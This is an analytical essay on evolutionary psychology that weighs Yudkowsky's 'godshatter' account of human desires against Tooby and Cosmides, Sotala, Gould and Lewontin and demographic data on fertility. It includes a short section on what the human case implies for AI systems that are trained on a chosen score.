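Yudkowsky's claim that humans share the same complex designs is stricter than Tooby and Cosmides's, because he allows only one exception, differences between men and women. He asks why any other pair of complex designs would persist side by side, rather than the better one replacing the other. Tooby and Cosmides explained in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) that this can happen when a strategy does better the rarer it is. For example, an aggressive animal does well among timid ones and badly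 among other aggressive ones, so a population can settle into a stable mixture. They doubted that this explains much of the inherited variation in human personality, because sexual reproduction shuffles genes and would break up any design that needs many of them. But they could not rule out that everyone carries the genes for two designs and a single gene determines which one develops.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised similar objections. One also disputed his premise that a gene must be nearly universal before selection can favour a second gene that depends on it. If the second gene gives a 5% advantage to people who have the first, and 20% of people have the first, the average advantage is 1%. That is still enough for the second gene to spread, provided it does no harm on its own. This objection is right, and it means that simple combinations of genes can vary between people. It weakens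 the conclusion about mechanisms with dozens of parts much less, since each additional rare part reduces the average advantage further.

Tooby and Cosmides supported the conclusion with genetic data that Yudkowsky doesn't use. About 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups, and only about 7% between "races". They also allow for inherited differences of degree, so everyone might have the same psychological mechanisms for aggression while some people inherit a lower threshold for it. This would be enough for Yudkowsky's account, which requires people to share their basic desires but not to feel them equally strongly.

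### Whether a creature could want fitness itself

Tooby and Cosmides think that the goal of maximizing fitness is probably impossible to build into any computational system, while Yudkowsky thinks that a planner that pursues only reproduction is possible "in principle". These views are closer than they sound. In their paper on universality, Tooby and Cosmides call a mind with only general-purpose procedures "an evolutionary impossibility", but Yudkowsky's planner also starts life with a library of facts about what usually helps reproduction.

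Tooby and Cosmides partly answer the idea that a library of facts could replace human drives, though they were not writing about Yudkowsky. In *The Past Explains the Present*, they argue that even deliberate planning depends on categories that past selection shaped. A planner who wants to help siblings has to recognize them, and one who wants to avoid danger has to recognize dangerous situations. A planner with a library of facts would therefore still need much of the specialized machinery they describe. But that machinery could supply its results to a planner with a single goal as well as to a set of feelings, so Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what is possible. The two sides agree about what selection could actually have produced.

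### One planner or many specialists

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes animals as having inborn rewards and humans as adding a general ability to plan how to get them. Tooby and Cosmides describe much of human reasoning as specialized too. Yudkowsky knew that he differed from them on this point or a related one. In a comment under *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, which he published ten days before *Thou Art Godshatter*, he wrote that they were nearer the truth than the social scientists they criticized but had gone slightly too far the other way. He described his 2002 paper as an incomplete reply to them.

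Yudkowsky, like Tooby and Cosmides, compares the mind to the body, but he uses the heart to make a different point. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to deal with poisons, and they expect the mind to have separate organs for its separate problems. Yudkowsky writes in the 2002 paper that the heart supplies oxygen, which the body uses for everything, and is not an organ for running down prey. He expects the parts of the mind to do internal jobs, such as forming concepts, that serve any purpose. On his view, a person uses largely the same abilities to choose a husband and to find food.

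The two accounts hardly differ on sugar, so siblings are a better test. A general planner with an inborn aversion to sex with siblings would avoid sex with anyone it believed to be a sibling. But in Lieberman and colleagues' study, years of living together predicted younger siblings' aversion better than their beliefs about kinship did. This suggests that the aversion depends on a separate mechanism for identifying siblings, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. For altruism, beliefs about kinship mattered too, which fits Tooby and Cosmides' view less well.

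Anger doesn't fit the godshatter account well either. People plan how to get apples, but they rarely plan how to get angry. Anger is more like what Tooby and Cosmides call a mode of operation, which changes how a person acts in a certain kind of situation. In his essay on anger, Yudkowsky sounds much like them when he speaks of "the neural circuitry of anger." The godshatter essay's picture of rewards plus a planner is simpler than the one he uses when he discusses a particular emotion.

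### The goal that evolution did not have

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes evolution as a "blind idiot god" whose "monomaniacal" focus on inclusive fitness was "not faithfully transmitted" to the brains it created. Tooby and Cosmides warned about this sort of language in 1990. Physicists can say that a muon "wants" to decay without misleading anyone, but Tooby and Cosmides thought that talk of evolution's goals had misled many biologists into seeing animals as striving for fitness.

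Yudkowsky doesn't make that mistake, and he uses the metaphor to argue against it. In the essay on anger, he explains that evolution, as he uses the word, is a statistical regularity in the reproductive history of ancestors. Tooby and Cosmides use such language too, though more sparingly. They put "designed" in quotation marks and compare selection to an engineer without foresight.

The metaphor is still misleading in the phrase about faithful transmission, which suggests that something tried to pass on a goal and failed. Literally, genes for liking sugar became common because people who had them left more children. As far as anyone knows, no gene for wanting inclusive fitness ever competed with them and lost.

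Developers want something from the AI system they train. They also choose a score that training uses to adjust it, and the system may end up pursuing something different from either. In natural selection, reproductive success corresponds to the score, and human wants correspond to what the system ends up pursuing. Nothing corresponds to the developers, because nobody wanted humans to maximize their fitness. The human case can therefore show that a creature need not pursue the measure that shaped it. It doesn't show a maker failing to get what it wanted, though a reader who takes the "blind idiot god" literally will think it does.

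### Sotala's warning

Kaj Sotala, a regular contributor to LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, worried that its members trusted evolutionary explanations too much. He wrote *Problems in evolutionary psychology* (2010) for amateurs and said he thought most serious researchers already knew about the problems.

Sotala's first complaint is that evolutionary stories are too easy to invent. For example, people may avoid unpleasant thoughts about themselves because such thoughts are painful, as a hand avoids a hot stove. But an amateur might explain this as an adaptation for deceiving others, since people hide their faults better when they don't admit them to themselves. Even if a trait would have been useful, it may not have evolved. Sotala takes an example from Yudkowsky, in which scientists expected insects to limit their own breeding under certain conditions,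 but the insects ate their competitors' young instead. A useful trait can also evolve only if each genetic step toward it is an advantage, and usually nobody knows whether such a route existed.

Sotala distinguishes using evolution to explain a well-known trait from using it to predict one that nobody has looked for. He thinks explanations have limited value because their assumptions are almost impossible to check, while predictions can be tested with ordinary experiments. One of his readers described an ideal study, in which researchers would start from a known fact, infer something about past conditions, use that to predict a new fact about people today, and then test the prediction. The sibling study comes fairly close to this. The godshatter essay offers explanations of well-known tastes, which is the use of evolution that Sotala trusts least.

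Sotala also disputes the taste-bud example, in which Yudkowsky assumes that the mechanism has stayed the same while the world around it has changed. Sotala replies that genes build a brain with the help of the environment a child grows up in, which has changed too. Modern people may therefore differ from their ancestors in what they want as well as in what they can get. Tooby and Cosmides would agree that the environment helps build the brain, since they hold that evolution stores information in the environment as well as in the genes, and that development depends on both.

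Sotala made concessions as well. He had suggested that men's greater strength and women's childbearing might explain why most societies are patriarchal, even if the sexes had no inborn psychological differences. A reader answered that selection strong enough to give men and women different bodies was unlikely to have left their minds the same. Sotala called this an excellent point and said he now thought mental sex differences more likely.

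### Three claims about AI

The argument that runs from human evolution to AI combines three claims, and they need very different amounts of Tooby and Cosmides' programme.

The existence claim is that strong selection for one criterion can produce an agent that does not hold that criterion as its goal. One example is enough to establish it. The claim requires that selection for reproduction shaped human brains and that people nevertheless don't have inclusive fitness as their goal, which is the negative half of the formula about adaptation-executers. It doesn't depend on how many mechanisms the mind has or on the details of life in the Pleistocene. Sotala's doubts about particular evolutionary stories don't affect it either, because people who use condoms show the mismatch however their desires arose. The claim would fail if people turned out to pursue reproductive success.

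Yudkowsky's "in principle" also matters most for the existence claim. If Tooby and Cosmides were right that no computational system could have fitness as its goal, people would lack that goal for a reason specific to fitness. We could then learn little from the human case about an AI trained on something that a system can represent, such as winning at chess. The human case is instructive only if a creature could have had fitness as its goal and selection still produced one without it.

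The correlates claim is that such an agent instead wants things that were correlated with the criterion in the past. This claim depends much more on the programme, because it requires that human desires are mostly adaptations and that each was linked to reproduction in its ancestral environment. It does not require many specialized mechanisms, since a few crude rewards could each have had such a link. The claim is strong for sugar and sex but weaker for music, which may be a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else. In that case, the love of Bach never had its own link to reproduction. The claim also depends on independent knowledge of past conditions, without which anyone can invent a past in which a given taste was useful.

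The claim that we should expect the same mismatch when developers train an AI on a chosen objective takes the least from evolutionary psychology. It depends on why the mismatch arose in humans and whether the same causes operate in training. Tooby and Cosmides attribute the mismatch to selection acting only on the mechanisms that produce behaviour, never on behaviour directly. Training is similar in that it adjusts a network according to its outputs without inspecting its goals.

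Yudkowsky's own explanation gives the claim less support. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he attributes human desires to the limits of early brains and to evolution's inability to start over, as an engineer would have done. He had also written in the 2002 paper that human designers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and change several parts at once. If AI developers worked like that engineer, his account would give them no reason to expect the same result. In practice, their method is somewhere in between. They adjust a network in many small steps according to a score, as selection adjusts a species, but they choose the score and the data, and they can stop and start again.

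## Whether people act to maximize reproduction

The existence claim fails if people do pursue reproductive success. Tooby and Cosmides aimed their sentence about adaptation-executers at human behavioural ecologists, who thought that in effect people do. Behavioural ecologists study how choices about food, marriage and children affect how many descendants people leave. They expect people to adjust to local conditions, so a herder and a hunter who behave quite differently may both be doing what leaves the most descendants where they live.

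Some members of the school made stronger claims than others. In 1988 Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of human societies comes from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Richard Alexander claimed only that culture had followed the interests of the genes more closely than people might have imagined. William Irons proposed that the things a society counts as success usually make biological success probable. None of these claims requires people to think about their genes. The anthropologist Symons, a critic of the school, reports in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that its members vehemently denied that people consciously try to maximize their fitness.

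### The evidence for flexible adjustment

Foraging is the simplest example. Under the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager does best to leave a patch of food that is running out when the return per minute falls to the average she can get overall, counting travel. Suppose a woman picks 100 grams of berries from a bush in the first five minutes, 60 in the next five, then 30, then 15. If the next bush is ten minutes' walk away, she does best to leave after ten minutes, averaging 8 grams per minute of walking and picking. If it is thirty minutes away, she does best to stay for fifteen. The third five minutes bring in 6 grams a minute, which is less than 8 but more than the 4 or so she can average when bushes are thirty minutes apart.

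Tooby and Cosmides accept that foragers approximately follow this rule. That is good evidence that their behaviour is flexible but poor evidence that they aim to maximize reproduction, since anyone who just wanted a lot of berries would do the same.

The review *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers in the Kalahari Desert carry their children for longer where there are many predators, which delays the next pregnancy. The delay might well increase the number of children who survive. But a mother who was only afraid for the child she already had would do the same.

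Most of the quantitative evidence concerns men's status. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) pooled 288 results from 46 studies of how closely the two are related. Its measures of status were strength, hunting skill, wealth and political influence, and its measures of reproductive success included numbers of wives, births and surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31, so status would account for about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. The correlation was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who farm garden plots, 0.18 among plough farmers and 0.29 among herders, but these differences were not statistically significant.

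The same analysis gave a correlation of 0.80 for other primates. The comparison is uneven because the primate studies related a male's rank only to his mating success, while the human average includes outcomes such as child mortality, which status affects little. The human results also vary a lot around that average. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that warriors had more surviving children than other men among the Yanomamö of the Amazon but not among the Waorani, who live in much the same way.

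*The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, a long-running study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, found that men who could win fights had more children within marriage for their age. So did men respected for their skill or character, and fewer of their children died. The respected men also married women who had their first child earlier, which seems to be the main way status leads to more children there.

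Some of this still holds in rich countries. Liu and Lummaa (2013) cite a study of Swedish men aged 45 to 55 in 2000, which found that those of low status were more likely never to have married. They also cite similar results from Brazil, Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

The godshatter account says that men want status for its own sake, which would produce these same correlations, so the behavioural ecologists' evidence helps that account. Present-day foragers are an imperfect guide to the Pleistocene, but data on them provide some of the independent evidence that the correlates claim needs about status.

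### The 1990 exchange

In 1990 Paul Turke defended the school in the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology*. Symons replied, as did Tooby and Cosmides. Turke argued that we can learn about human consciousness by studying which behaviours raise reproductive success. He saw consciousness as an ability to imagine social situations, which evolved to cope with the new conditions culture keeps producing.

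Tooby and Cosmides' main reply is that a match between behaviour and fitness needs an explanation. The coastlines of the Americas and Africa also match, but that explains nothing until someone describes how continents move. If a behaviour helps people reproduce, and not by accident, some mechanism in them must produce it, and only past selection could have built that mechanism.

They also deny that flexible behaviour is evidence of a general pursuit of fitness. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* typically starts as a female and becomes male when it is the largest in its group. Its sex depends on circumstances, but every fish has the same rule. Human behaviour could likewise vary between societies because people have many fixed rules of this kind.

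Turke asked why the last 500 generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the last 500 should instead be compared with the last 50,000, which are a hundred times more important. Their answer is reasonable for complex adaptations, which need many genetic changes, but weaker for simple ones. They themselves make an exception for herding peoples' ability to digest milk as adults.

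Symons borrowed Turke's comparison with chess to argue that a mind whose only rule was to maximize fitness would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", with no way of choosing a move. He then went through Turke's examples. One was the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's finding that Yanomamö men who had killed had more children than men of the same age who had not. Turke took this as evidence that the men have an adaptation for seeking a reputation for fierceness. But men who imitated successful neighbours, or wanted whatever their culture honoured, would produce the same figures.

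Another example was Tibetan polyandry, in which a woman has more than one husband. Crook and Crook had concluded from family records that it can raise reproductive success under certain conditions. Symons pointed out that those conditions include landlords, monasteries and taxes, none of which has existed long enough for selection to have shaped a mechanism for dealing with them.

Symons gives the example of smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. An anthropologist who lived with them had known Efe to get a twelve-hour supply by walking four and a half hours to a village, working for two hours and walking back. Men who smoked were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. This behavior is hard to explain as a pursuit of reproduction, but it makes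 sense if the drugs act on reward mechanisms that evolved without them.

Symons was right that counting offspring reveals little about which mechanism is at work, but he went too far in suggesting that it reveals almost nothing about the mind. Counts of offspring in new conditions can distinguish, at least roughly, between people who pursue reproduction as a goal and people who follow old cues. When conditions changed, people pursuing the goal would find new ways to reach it, while people following the cues would often have fewer children than they could. Symons himself used offspring counts this way when he remarked that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they know they could have.

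### Executing and maximizing as two descriptions

A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay about adaptation-executers thought its distinction between executing adaptations and maximizing fitness was confused. The reader compared it to calling Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, an instruction-executer rather than a maximizer of its position. Deep Blue maximizes by executing instructions, and the reader argued that an organism likewise executes adaptations to maximize its *expected* fitness. In an unfamiliar environment, its expectations will be wrong, just as Deep Blue can misjudge a position and lose. The reader added that nobody had ever claimed that organisms maximize their actual fitness.

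The objection is partly correct, since both descriptions can be true of the same animal in its usual habitat. Other readers replied that Deep Blue calculates how well it is doing at chess, while nothing in a person calculates fitness. The first reader answered that every maximizer uses some internal stand-in for what it maximizes. Deep Blue did rely on such stand-ins, for example by counting the pieces on each side.

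But Deep Blue's program also contained the rules of chess. When its search found a forced checkmate, it would give up any number of pieces to get there, so the real goal overrode the stand-ins. If people worked this way, someone who learned that contraception prevents children would lose interest in it, but preventing children is why people use it. So the two descriptions predict different behaviour in exactly the cases that matter for AI, where an agent understands that a stand-in it values no longer serves the original criterion.

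One of the readers also complained that expected fitness can be used to explain anything, even the suicide of a childless teenager. The defender replied that adaptive explanations were never meant to cover brain damage, disease and the like. That is fair, but it doesn't account for healthy, well-informed adults who decide to have two children. The defender's more interesting suggestion, which can be tested, was that condoms may let families compete better by putting more into fewer children.

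### Do small families leave more descendants?

As countries grow richer, death rates fall first and then birth rates, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition. Some of the richest societies in history now have the lowest birth rates ever recorded, even though parents there could afford to raise more children than their ancestors did.

Low fertility does not by itself show that people have stopped maximizing reproduction, because having fewer children can lead to more grandchildren. A couple whose six children have one child each has six grandchildren, while a couple whose three children have three each has nine. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church registers to follow families in pre-industrial Finland for three generations, and reports signs of such a trade-off between the number of children and how well those children did.

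In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012), Goodman, Koupil and Lawson looked for the same thing in a modern country. They followed 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants, until the end of 2009. Their data covered the parents' occupations and family size, and each later generation's school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriages and children.

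To measure long-term success, they estimated how many more children each descendant was likely to have, given the descendant's age, sex and number of children so far. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member and added up the results. A granddaughter who was likely to have 1.6 more children would add 0.4, because a grandchild's relatedness is one-quarter.

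Small families did bring social advantages. Cohort members whose parents had one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those whose parents had seven or more. They also had higher incomes and went to university more often. Smaller advantages were still detectable in the cohort's grandchildren. Sweden is not unusual in this respect. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) describes poorer schooling and lower income among people with many siblings as typical of modern rich societies.

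The more children cohort members had, the higher their estimated long-term fitness. The relationship was nearly linear, did not flatten even for the largest families, and held for people from both richer and poorer homes. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from small families were no more likely to survive, marry or have children than those from large families. Cohort members had an average of 1.7 children, far fewer than would have given them the most descendants.

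The study covers only people born in one hospital, in a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and it assumes that the birth and death rates of 2009 will continue. People who have many children may also differ from those who have few, for instance by being healthier, and this could hide a real reduction in each child's reproductive success as families grow. The few generations studied may not include a disaster in which inherited wealth decides whose children live. But that reduction would have to be very large for two children to produce the most descendants, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign of it.

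### Why birth rates fell

One explanation is that old mechanisms are working in new conditions. In the simplest version, people evolved to want sex, and contraception now separates sex from children. This version is incomplete, because Swedish birth rates were already falling in the nineteenth century, long before the pill, and because people also have views about how many children they want.

Goodman and colleagues describe a fuller version proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. In his account, selection gave people a drive for wealth and status and a tendency to weigh these against the number of children they have. This worked while wealth and status helped children survive and have children of their own. In a modern economy, almost every child survives and few people are too poor to have children, but parents can always raise a child's status further by spending more on schooling.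 They therefore keep investing long after the extra spending has stopped adding descendants.

The Swedish results fit this well, but a drive that trades children for status is hard to demonstrate. Kaplan's proposed mechanism passes one of Tooby and Cosmides's two tests, the one about present behaviour. It is harder to establish that it passes the other, which is whether it would have left the most descendants under past conditions. The modest correlations between status and reproduction give only partial support.

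A second, more economic explanation is that parents have fewer children because raising one who can compete with other people's has become expensive. The sociologist Douglas Downey points out that a welfare state pays for basic schooling whatever the size of the family, while parents pay for extras such as private tuition and have to divide them among their children. A small family should then make the most difference where parents can afford extras. Goodman and colleagues did find that small families brought the largest gains in education where the parents were already well off.

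In one version of this explanation, parents still maximize fitness because their investment eventually produces more descendants. The Swedish data count against that version. Without it, the explanation describes what parents are trading but not why they care so much about their children's position and so little about how many children they have. Kaplan's proposal gives a reason for that, so the two explanations are more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest.

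A third possibility is that small families spread as a norm, with people wanting roughly as many children as those around them have or approve of. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that behavioural ecologists usually treated social learning as a limit on the information available for people's decisions. They have begun to take social learning more seriously because low fertility so clearly fails to maximize fitness.

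Symons noticed that everyone knows of couples with ordinary means who have very large families, yet hardly anyone copies them. A norm of small families would explain this. It would also explain small families among people who invest little in their children and so have less reason to limit their number. The Swedish registers can't separate norms from investment, because they record births, marks and incomes but not how many children people thought it proper to have. A better test would compare places where the norm arrived before raising children became more costly to places where it arrived afterwards.

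### Children as one goal among others

Whichever explanation is right, many people clearly want children. About three-quarters of the Swedish cohort had at least one, and those who did had 2.3 on average. But a couple can satisfy this desire with a few children. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible would have kept having children until another would have reduced the total, and most people in Sweden stopped well before that point.

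If these parents were maximizing reproduction and misjudged how a small family would affect their number of great-grandchildren, they must have been thinking about great-grandchildren or have had some mechanism that tracked distant descendants. They knew that a third child would mean more children, and they could expect it to grow up.

Behavioural ecologists have largely conceded that people in rich countries do not act to maximize reproduction. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, they assumed that people there were unlikely to be maximizing their fitness, which may be partly why they studied them so little. They have a better case for fitness maximization in small-scale societies, where the things people want still tend to lead to more children, but that tendency makes it hard to tell whether people there want reproduction itself. In twentieth-century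 Sweden, getting the things people wanted no longer tended to lead to more children, which is what the existence claim requires.

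## Human motives as by-products of evolution

The correlates claim is that, even if people don't pursue reproduction itself, they want only things that once went along with it. This is easier to doubt than the existence claim. Many biologists accept that natural selection built the human brain but think that much of what people want is a by-product. If they are right, looking for an ancestral benefit behind every desire is a mistake.

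### The spandrels of San Marco

The best-known statement of this view is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin. It begins with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Where the arches meet, they leave four tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. Any dome set on four arches leaves such spaces, and the artists made use of them afterwards, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist to hold them.

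Their second example is Aztec human sacrifice. The anthropologist Michael Harner had proposed that it made up for a shortage of meat, since people sometimes ate the victims' limbs. Gould and Lewontin answer that sacrifice was part of a religion and a system of ranks and tribute, and that the supply of bodies was a by-product. Only privileged people ate the meat, and they already had enough.

Gould and Lewontin accuse biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits and then inventing a use for each. If a trait looks badly designed, the biologists call it a compromise between several uses, so that selection still explains everything. The division itself can be mistaken. On their account, the human chin is only the result of two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, though it looks like a trait with a purpose. Yudkowsky's list of human desires raises the same problem, because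 nobody knows whether "a love of singing" is one trait or a name for several.

In the paper, Gould was attacking the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms. He later said, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, that it was not an attempt to discredit natural selection, "which obviously happens".

### Explanations that cannot fail

Gould and Lewontin's most damaging example is a study of jealousy in birds. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away. He did this once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but attacked both much less in the later trials. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat only while he can still father the chicks.

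Gould and Lewontin point out that the male may simply have recognized the same dummy. Barash could have checked by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that eastern bluebirds might have trouble finding new mates, which would make jealousy too risky, and concluded that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory.

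Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if no careful study can contradict it. The complaint is fair here, but it is normal to replace a failed explanation with another of the same kind, as a mechanic who finds that the battery is sound will check the alternator next. The important thing is that the new explanation is tested too, and this one could have been, by counting the unpaired females of each species.

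Such tests are harder for human emotions. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung, 2024) collects evolutionary explanations of depression. Some researchers think it kept our ancestors out of fights with dominant members of the group. Others think it stopped them abandoning a project too soon after a setback, or kept their attention on a difficult social problem until they solved it. Still others think depression has no use and is a failure of the mechanisms that regulate sadness. All of these sound plausible, and deciding between them takes facts about prehistoric life that are very hard to get.

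### Chance, linked growth and constraint

Gould and Lewontin list several ways in which a trait can become common without being useful. One is genetic drift, a chance change in how common a gene is. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even helpful ones. A mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so about 98 out of 100 mutations with a 1% advantage are lost. In a small population, drift can also make a slightly harmful gene universal. Tooby and Cosmides accept this but think drift matters little for the mind, because selection acts on any feature with a significant effect on reproduction, and drift mainly shapes the rest.

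Linked growth, in which a change in one part of the body also changes another, is more relevant to human motives. Gould and Lewontin think the front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. A museum display they quote suggested that the tiny legs helped the animal get up from lying down. Linked growth can also change brains. In mice, selection on body size alone changes brain size by about 3.4% for every 10% change in body weight.

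Jerry Fodor gives another example in the London Review of Books. Soviet researchers bred foxes only for tameness, but many of the descendants also had drooping ears and spotted coats. Historians of the experiment have since argued that the foxes came from fur farms where some of these traits already existed, which weakens the example. Still, it is well established that one gene can affect several traits.

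Finally, development limits what selection can produce. Changes early in an embryo's growth disrupt all the later growth that depends on them, so they rarely survive. In Fodor's example, pigs lack wings because their bodies have nowhere to put them, not because winged pigs died out. Yudkowsky himself relies on this kind of constraint when he argues that selection had to add planning to a brain already run by rewards.

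### Gould's claim about the brain

A by-product can become useful later. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that helps its bearer now but did not evolve for its present use. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew.

Gould later applied the idea to people. He accepted that selection made the human brain large but thought that most of what it can do was never selected for. Reading is his clearest case, because writing is only about five thousand years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently. He suggested that art, commerce, war and even language might also be by-products. In a remark that Tooby and Cosmides quote, Lewontin went further and proposed that human cognition as a whole might be a side effect of brain size.

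Tooby and Cosmides reply that selection is the only known process that keeps changes *because* they work. An eye has a lens, an iris that adjusts to the light and a retina at the right distance, and drift and side effects could assemble these only by extraordinary luck. By the same argument, a by-product should solve a problem no better than chance would. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so something it did must have been useful enough to make up for the energy a larger brain needed.

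The argument from complexity to natural selection works well for colour vision, but it applies only to inherited organization. Fluent reading is also complex and well suited to its purpose, but people learn it rather than inherit it. Researchers therefore have to show that the organization of a human ability isn't learned before they can infer selection from its complexity. The argument is also weaker for desires, which may not be complex. A liking for music could be very strong without having parts that fit together like those of an eye.

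Cosmides and Tooby ask researchers who call a trait an adaptation to provide evidence of special design and show that no mechanism built for a different or broader problem explains the trait better. Buss and colleagues hold Gould to a similar standard, arguing that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should say which adaptation it comes with and why the two go together. The claim that art is a by-product of a large brain does neither, and it doesn't explain why people everywhere make art rather than do any of the many other things a large brain makes possible.

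The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticised the cathedral example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that the curved triangles under a dome are properly called pendentives, and that builders had other ways to fill the corners. He argued that the builders of St Mark's chose pendentives partly because their smooth surface suited mosaics. If so, the example shows a designer choosing between options. Something still had to fill the corners, however, so Dennett's point weakens the illustration more than the argument. Gould and Lewontin could have made the same argument with a real by-product, such as the colour of blood.

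Fodor's objection is more radical. He asks whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings, and argues that selection can't distinguish two traits that always occur together, because it has no intentions, as a breeder does. This seems wrong about causes. White bears would have caught fewer seals on brown ice, so they benefited from matching their surroundings. But a bear inherits only a white coat. Similarly, a sweet tooth was useful because it led people to calories, but they inherited only a liking for sweetness. Selection could not separate the two before the invention of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories.

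### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that evolutionary psychology cannot achieve its aims. She summarized the argument in ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020). Suppose people today have some mental mechanism for avoiding predators. To explain it by ancestral selection, a researcher has to show that prehistoric people had the same kind of mechanism, that selection favoured it for doing the same job, and that people have it now because they inherited it. Smith calls this the matching problem. A resemblance isn't enough, because similar experiences could produce similar minds in both periods without people inheriting a specific mechanism.

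Biologists can meet these conditions for the heart. Maung cites fossil hearts that resemble modern ones, related species that share the pumping mechanism, and models of how efficiently different hearts move blood. Thoughts, however, leave no fossils, and Maung considers related species a poor guide to human thought because our line split from the chimpanzees' about six million years ago and even communities of the same ape species behave differently.

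Smith also rejects the idea that we can work out ancient mechanisms from the problems ancient people faced. "Avoiding predators" could be one problem or several, such as avoiding snakes and avoiding leopards, and each of those divides further. If we can't determine how many problems there were, we don't know how many mechanisms to look for.

An evolutionary psychologist replied to Smith in ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible*. The psychologist accepts most of her premises, including her conditions, but finds a solution in her own paper. Smith considers it highly plausible that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because all mammals have it, as do birds. The psychologist argues that if comparing species can solve the matching problem for blinking, it can also solve it for other mental traits that humans share with their relatives.

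This answer is convincing as far as it goes, and it sorts Yudkowsky's list of desires quite well. Other primates seek out sweet fruit, mate eagerly and look after their young, and many compete for rank. It would be strange if our ancestors had lost these motives and modern people had then relearned them. The desires to argue persuasively and to discover important truths have no such close parallels in other primates.

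The reply acknowledges that traits found only in humans are harder cases. For language, it cites evidence that stretches of DNA regulating the gene *FOXP2* changed unusually fast in the human line. People with rare mutations in this gene have trouble with speech, but the gene also does other things, and the reply calls the evidence suggestive at best. It relies instead on the general point that scientists accept the explanation that best accounts for all the facts, without direct proof of every part.

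That is a reasonable standard, so the matching problem doesn't make the field impossible. But for traits found only in humans, the main rival to an evolutionary explanation is usually learning, and many experiments can't distinguish between them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* notes that finding the same response in many populations doesn't show where the response came from. One of its examples is men's supposed preference for women with a waist-to-hip ratio of about 0.7, which some later studies in other societies did not find.

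### The love of music

The love of music is a good test case from Yudkowsky's list of desires because people everywhere seem to have it, music takes time and energy, and its use is not obvious.

The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that music is "auditory cheesecake". People like cheesecake because they evolved tastes for sugar and fat, and it delivers a concentrated dose of both. In Pinker's view, music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech, picking out separate sounds, responding to emotional cries and moving in rhythm. Pinker meets Buss and colleagues' demand by naming the adaptations and explaining how music draws on them. His account predicts that researchers will find no inherited mechanisms specific to music, and that music will please people to the extent that it resembles the sounds those older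 abilities respond to.

Savage, Loui and colleagues argue in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* (2021) that music helped hold groups together. Primates bond by grooming one another, which takes too long in a large group, while many people can sing or dance at once. Savage and colleagues think music began as a cultural invention and that selection then favoured people who were better at it or enjoyed it more. Their account predicts that making music together brings people closer than comparable activities do.

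Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues published a rival account, *Origins of music in credible signaling* (2021), in the same journal issue. They doubt that bonding explains music, because people can become close in easier ways, such as talking. They propose instead that music evolved to carry information that is hard to fake. A group that dances and sings in close coordination must have practised together, so it shows outsiders that it would make a strong ally or a dangerous enemy. A mother who sings to her baby shows that she is nearby and paying attention to it. This account predicts that listeners will judge a group's unity by how well it performs, and that songs for infants will have a recognizable form that babies respond to without having learned it.

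The evidence that singing evolved to bond groups is mixed. In a 2015 study, Eiluned Pearce and colleagues followed new adult-education classes for seven months. Members of the singing classes felt close to one another sooner than members of the craft and writing classes, but the others caught up by the end. Singing seems to speed up bonding, which could have mattered in early human groups that often met strangers. But a by-product could have the same effect, so this result can't show that selection favoured singing because it speeds up bonding.

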